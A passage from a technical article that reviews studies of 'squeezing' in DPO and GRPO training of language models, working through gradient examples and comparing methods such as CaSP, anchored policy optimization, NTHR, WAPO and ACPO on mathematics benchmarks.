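| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 23.1 |

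Logits-SAM also improved two related methods, SLiC and CPO. But the gains depend on $\rho$. The Pythia figures in the table use $\rho = 0.0001$. At 0.001, the win rate against the chosen Reddit summaries fell to 29.9 per cent, below ordinary DPO. The logits-SAM results also come from a search over several values of $\rho$, whereas DPO used recommended settings.

The improvement may have a cause other than less squeezing. In the Mistral run, logits-SAM reached about the same training loss as the standard optimiser but a lower loss on held-out data, so it may have generalised better, as SAM often does in other kinds of training. The paper also reports that the trace of the logit Hessian, a measure of curvature, fell from 273 to 259. If this is the cross-entropy Hessian from the theory, its trace at each position is $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, and the drop would mean slightly more concentrated predictions,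 which would be hard to reconcile with less squeezing as the main cause.

The last test repeated Razin and colleagues' on-policy refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. Ordinary DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 77.0 per cent, while DPO with logits-SAM, which corrects the logit update, raised it to 81.4. Filtering out the half of the pairs with the most similar responses, as measured by CHES score, helped more, and ordinary DPO on the rest raised the rate to 84.6. Combining the two methods raised it to 93.2. The order was the same on held-out prompts, but the percentages match a test set of only 65 prompts. If the set was that small, logits-SAM's advantage over ordinary DPO was three refusals.

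## Squeezing in reinforcement learning on the model's own samples

On-policy DPO should cause less squeezing because a model seldom samples tokens to which it assigns low probability. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model keeps generating new answers as it trains and a program checks each one, so every penalised answer is the model's own. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 still report squeezing in this setting, which suggests that it does not require off-policy data. Another study finds that training can collapse without the penalties that cause squeezing.

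### Group relative policy optimization

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the developers of the DeepSeekMath model introduced in 2024. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, often eight. A checker then gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

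$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the log-probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative advantage. The group average replaces the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a wrong answer with nineteen sound steps and one mistake gets a penalty on all twenty steps.

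*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that with such rewards GRPO is a form of preference optimisation between two groups. If a share $q$ of the answers is right, each right answer has weight $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each wrong one $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Wrong answers are therefore penalised more heavily on questions where they are rarer. The penalty on each is 0.33 when 10 per cent of the answers are right, and 3 when 90 per cent are.

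### The expected push from a wrong token

In a single context, a penalty on token $y$ raises the logit of each alternative $i$ by $s\,p_i$. On-policy training applies that penalty only when the model samples $y$, which happens with probability $p_y$. So the expected push on an alternative is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i] = s\,p_y\,p_i$$

*Beyond the Sampled Token* gives the same product. But the product describes an average over many samples, and when "beige" appears in a wrong answer, it still gets the full penalty.

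The table shows the expected push in the colour example, with $s = 1$, for three possible wrong words.

| Wrong word | blue | green | red | beige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | −0.0900 | +0.0540 | +0.0270 | +0.0090 |
| "Red" | +0.0270 | +0.0018 | −0.0291 | +0.0003 |
| "Beige" | +0.0090 | +0.0006 | +0.0003 | −0.0099 |

A single penalty on "beige" moves the logits eleven times as far as one on "blue", but the model samples "blue" 90 times as often, so penalties on "blue" have about eight times the effect when averaged over samples. On-policy sampling makes penalties on rare tokens infrequent, but it doesn't change how much each penalty raises the other logits relative to one another. The logit of "blue" still rises 15 times as much as that of "green", whether the penalised word is "red" or "beige".

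GRPO also rewards right answers. If $a_i$ is the average advantage of the answers that continue with token $i$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average over all tokens the model samples in that context, the full expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i] = s\,p_i\,(a_i - \bar{a})$$

where $s$ now leaves out the advantage. Suppose the question asks for the colour of the sea, the checker accepts "blue" and "green", and the model gives the four words their usual probabilities. The model is right 96 per cent of the time, so in a large group each right answer has an advantage of 0.20 and each wrong one −4.9. With $s = 1$, the expected update raises "blue" from 0.900 to 0.918 and lowers "green" from 0.060 to 0.052, although both answers are right. The penalties on "red" and "beige" supply 96 per cent of the rise in the logit of "blue". Their heavy weight has made up for their rarity, so squeezing can matter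 even when every sample is fresh.

### A narrower range of answers

The studies mostly look for squeezing in test scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and pass@K is the chance that at least one of $K$ answers is. A model that always follows the same line of reasoning can have a high pass@1 and gain little from further attempts. *Beyond the Sampled Token* gives the expected number of different next tokens in $K$ draws as $\sum_i \big(1 - (1-p_i)^K\big)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Eight draws from the original colour distribution contain 1.7 different words on average, which falls to 1.05 after three penalties on "beige".

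In that paper, Ren and co-authors also tracked the average log-probability of the most likely token, the second most likely and so on, while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on easier mathematics questions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset. Under GRPO, the log-probability of the sampled tokens moved towards that of the top token, as happens when a model samples its top token more often. Training only on right answers sped this up, while training only on wrong answers slowed it but didn't stop it.

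The last result is fairly direct evidence of squeezing, because that run had no positive gradient to raise the top token. However, the comparison also suggests that rewards concentrate the model's predictions more than penalties do. This is consistent with the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average pass@256 was 76.4 per cent before training, 72.5 after training on right answers only and 80.3 after training on wrong answers only. If squeezing were the main cause of lost variety, the penalty-only run should have scored lowest.

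The paper's remedy, Candidate-aware Support Preservation (CaSP), shares part of the reward for each token in a right answer with the other likeliest tokens in that context. For wrong answers, it strengthens the penalty on a token only if that token was the likeliest one. Both changes apply only at high-entropy positions, where several continuations are plausible. In a small decision tree with six rewarded sequences, GRPO ended up producing only one of them. Adding a general entropy bonus recovered all six but cut accuracy to 0.48, whereas CaSP kept all six with an accuracy of 1.00.

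*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop called recursive space contraction. Rewards make the sampled path likelier and its alternatives less likely. Penalties then shift most of the probability they free to the path that already dominates. Once a good alternative becomes rare, the model stops sampling it, so training can't reward it. The paper calls this loss irreversible. On-policy training adds this problem to squeezing, since a fixed dataset would keep supplying the alternative.

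To estimate what a model loses by following only its top tokens, one study gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B successive prefixes of written solutions to 1,000 MATH problems. The next token in the solution was the model's top token 83.84 per cent of the time and among its top eight 97.47 per cent of the time. The study infers that squeezing would eliminate about 16 per cent of valid reasoning paths. The data can't support that, because they count matching tokens in one particular solution to each problem. A model that matched each token with 84 per cent probability would almost never reproduce a 100-token solution exactly, but it could still solve the problem in other words.

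Wang and colleagues add an anchor to each penalty. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, it also raises the total probability of the reference model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the wrong one. They say this brings back neglected alternatives. But the anchor changes each logit in proportion to the token's current probability, so it favours the most likely alternatives, just as the penalty does. In the colour example, raising the total probability of the other three words is the same as lowering that of the wrong one. With their settings, and a reference model that matches the current one, the anchor adds 0.9 to a penalty of 1.05 on "blue" but only 0.001 to the same penalty on "beige". The anchor therefore works much like CaSP's extra penalty on top tokens.

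The table shows pass@1 and pass@K as percentages, averaged over mathematics tests. $K$ is 256 in the CaSP runs, except for the 32-billion-parameter model, where it is 128. In the anchored runs, $K$ is 256 or 16, depending on the test.

| Method and model | Before training | GRPO | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSP, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.8 / 76.4 | 41.7 / 76.1 | 43.4 / 80.5 |
| CaSP, Qwen2.5-32B | 29.4 / 75.9 | 46.5 / 71.6 | 49.0 / 76.5 |
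| CaSP, Llama-3.2-3B | 14.2 / 68.9 | 23.3 / 69.5 | 24.0 / 70.8 |
| Anchored, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 / 71.9 | 42.7 / 70.6 | 43.6 / 73.4 |
| Anchored, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7 / 77.0 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 50.7 / 78.1 |
| Anchored, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8 / 55.1 | 25.1 / 43.8 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

GRPO improved pass@1 in every row. Pass@K usually fell, though in two cases by less than half a point. The same Llama model lost eleven points of pass@K in one study and gained slightly in the other, which used different training questions and a somewhat different set of tests. Both modified methods beat GRPO on both measures in every row, but the anchor recovered less than a third of Llama's eleven-point loss.

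These gains show that a less concentrated model finds more right answers, but not that squeezing caused the concentration. A stronger penalty on likely wrong tokens flattens the distribution regardless of what made it peaked. On one of the tests, the average top-token probability was 0.849 for the anchored Llama model and 0.878 under GRPO, a difference that rewards alone could have caused.

In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for squeezing, calling it a deeper cause of the stalled pass@K that others attribute to falling entropy. Their evidence is indirect because they didn't track the probabilities of top tokens. They found that pass@128 on one competition, AIME 2025, didn't rise steadily during GRPO, and they infer squeezing from the theory.

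Their method alternates GRPO with short phases of training on the model's own recent answers, favouring those to which it assigns the lowest probability. Many of these answers are wrong, so this training raises the probability of responses that GRPO penalises. Ren and Sutherland's SFT on rejected responses works similarly.

The pass@128 scores for SPS are more mixed than the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms the alternatives. Averaged over five competitions, SPS beat GRPO by 5 to 9 points in all three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences were +2, −2 and +4 points. In the run where SPS scored lower than GRPO, average single-answer accuracy also fell, from 8.7 to 5.6 per cent. The scores move in steps of 3.33 points, which suggests that each competition has 30 problems. The ten-point gain that the paper highlights on one competition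 would then be three more solved problems.

### Right answers that barely become likelier

Deng and colleagues, who include Ren and Sutherland, measured how one GRPO update on a single question changed the log-likelihood of that question's right answers. They sampled eight answers to each question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and started from the original model for each update. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems.

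Many right answers barely became likelier, and for a sizeable share of the DeepSeek model's questions they became less likely. The paper calls this lazy likelihood displacement. When all the penalties were removed from the update, the right answers usually gained more probability, often several times as much. Only the penalties differed, so the comparison shows that negative gradients can hold right answers back even when the model has just written every response.

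The wrong answers behind the smallest gains were often nearly right. Some contained a mostly sound solution, and others reached the correct result in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues attribute the displacement to tokens that right and wrong answers share. Their analysis uses the same kind of coefficient as Razin and colleagues' analysis of DPO. In the colour example, where penalising "beige" lowered "green" through ordinary squeezing, the coefficient was 0.74. It rises to 1.69 if the wrong answer also contains "green", but is only 0.01 if both answers contain "blue", because the model is already almost sure of that word. Penalties therefore do the most harm on steps that both answers share and the model is unsure about.

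So most of this displacement is probably not squeezing, although the two can occur together. The displacement also limits how well the on-policy remedy works. Wrong answers freshly sampled from the model have more probable tokens, but they can also be more similar to the right answers, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

The proposed fix, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), estimates how much penalising each token in a wrong answer would lower the probability of the right answers in the same group. It then weakens the penalty on the tokens with the largest effect. According to the paper, this reduced the displacement and improved mathematics scores for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Because NTHR selects tokens by this effect, it doesn't spare a token merely for being unlikely.

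Removing every penalty was a worse solution. It lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average performance by 1.3 per cent, and some right answers gained less probability than they did with penalties. One explanation in the paper is that squeezing had been moving probability towards right answers that the model was already confident in. Squeezing raises the probability of the top token whether it is right or wrong, so it can help a model that is mostly right.

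### Penalties that keep training stable

The evidence that penalties on unlikely tokens can stabilise training comes from experiments with clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of answers, which become stale as the model changes. For each token, GRPO divides the current probability by the probability at sampling time. Once this ratio falls below $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2, clipping stops the token's penalty. In the colour example, one penalty takes "beige" from 0.010 to 0.0016, a ratio of 0.16, so clipping blocks any further penalty from that sample. A penalty on "blue" gives a ratio of 0.98, so later updates can penalise it again.

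The ratio also multiplies the gradient, so a penalty weakens as its token becomes less likely, even before clipping stops it. Repeated penalties on one unlikely token therefore pose a smaller risk of squeezing in GRPO than in DPO.

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate clipping limits for rises and falls in token probability, to train SmolLM3-3B to answer questions from tables and text. With a tighter limit on falls, clipping removed more of the penalties, entropy rose, and the reward collapsed. The paper attributes this to the missing penalties on low-probability tokens. Tighter clipping also failed to make training more stable in runs with Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B.

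Changing the clipping limit affects many tokens at once, so the paper also trained the same model on mathematics problems with one kind of update at a time. It counted a token as likely if its probability was at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at that position.

| Updates kept | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on likely tokens | Falls | Stable, but improvement soon stops |
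| Rewards on unlikely tokens | Rises | Collapse into increasingly random text |
| Penalties on likely tokens | Rises | Collapse into increasingly random text |
| Penalties on unlikely tokens | Falls | Early improvement, then collapse into confident, repetitive or generic text |

The entropy changes match the single-context theory in all four cases. The last row is also better evidence on repetition than the DPO studies, because that run contained only the updates that should cause squeezing and ended in the low-entropy, repetitive output that Ren and Sutherland predicted. This took time, however, and the reward often improved first.

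The paper therefore agrees with the others about the direction of the effect, but they differ on whether training should concentrate probability more or less. Ordinary GRPO includes two kinds of update that spread probability out. If these outweigh the updates that concentrate it, penalties on unlikely tokens keep nonsense words from accumulating probability, and blocking the penalties removes a useful protection. If rewards on likely tokens have already made the model overconfident, the same penalties take probability from alternatives that might have been right.

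This also makes CaSP riskier than its scores suggest, because it strengthens penalties on likely tokens, and such penalties caused collapse when used alone. CaSP limits the stronger penalties to high-entropy positions and keeps all the rewards. In a run that applied CaSP to every token, pass@1 fell by 9.3 per cent, but that run also spread the rewards more widely, so the stronger penalties may not be the only cause.

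*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability* proposes WAPO, a method that drops penalties and updates only on answers that score above the group average. On two sets of questions that require several searches, WAPO beat the next best stable method by 3.2 to 10.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. It was roughly level on mathematics, although the mathematics-trained Qwen3-4B did worse on AIME 2025 with WAPO than with GRPO. Unlike the other runs without penalties, WAPO also kept a high pass@K. Those runs used different models, tasks and ways of weighting the answers, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

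### How stale samples change the balance

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) starts from two methods that take opposite approaches, though gains have been reported for both. AR-Lopti reduces the influence of low-probability tokens, while high-entropy training updates only the positions where the model is least certain, which often contain such tokens. The number of updates per batch may explain part of the disagreement, since the original experiments used 2 for AR-Lopti and 16 for high-entropy training.

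In the paper's derivation, the variance of a token's probability ratio grows roughly with $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability; the measured exponent was 1.90. Unlikely tokens therefore leave the range that clipping permits more often as samples become stale. In Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics with GRPO, unlikely tokens produced much larger gradients than likely ones when the samples were nearly fresh. With staler samples, clipping removed most of that contribution and likely tokens dominated the gradient.

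Squeezing should therefore be strongest with fresh samples, when rare wrong tokens are still penalised. With stale samples, the penalties that remain after clipping fall mainly on likely tokens, which flattens the distribution. Off-policy preference data has the opposite effect in DPO, which has no clipping, so results about off-policy training in one setting don't carry over to the other.

Clipping also changes the direction of training. In the paper's comparison, the clipped update pointed about 47 degrees away from the on-policy update, although the two were similar in size. Gradients from wrong answers matched the final direction better than those from right answers. A rule that happens to block many penalties can therefore change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

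The paper's own method, ACPO, sorts tokens into five bands by probability and allows a wider range of ratios in bands where the ratios vary more. This protects many updates on unlikely tokens, both rewards and penalties. The table gives the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics tests.

| Method | 2 updates per batch | 16 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| AR-Lopti | 33.4 | 26.5 |
| High-entropy training | 35.4 | 35.0 |
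| DAPO | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| ACPO | 39.9 | 38.7 |

Scaling down unlikely tokens did by far the most damage when clipping was already removing many of them. ACPO led DAPO by 2.7 points with stale samples, compared with 1.2 points otherwise. Both results fit the finding that excessive clipping of unlikely tokens can destabilise training. But neither method separates penalties from rewards, so the rewards on unlikely tokens may have mattered as much as the penalties.

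Sample freshness is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the disagreement. It works only if the studies that report harmful squeezing used fresher samples than the study that reports collapse without squeezing, and these studies also differ in their models and tasks. A cleaner experiment would train the same model with 2 and with 16 updates per batch, removing only the penalties on unlikely tokens in half the runs at each setting. If freshness decides whether squeezing helps or harms, removing these penalties should preserve pass@K with 2 updates and raise entropy towards collapse with 16.
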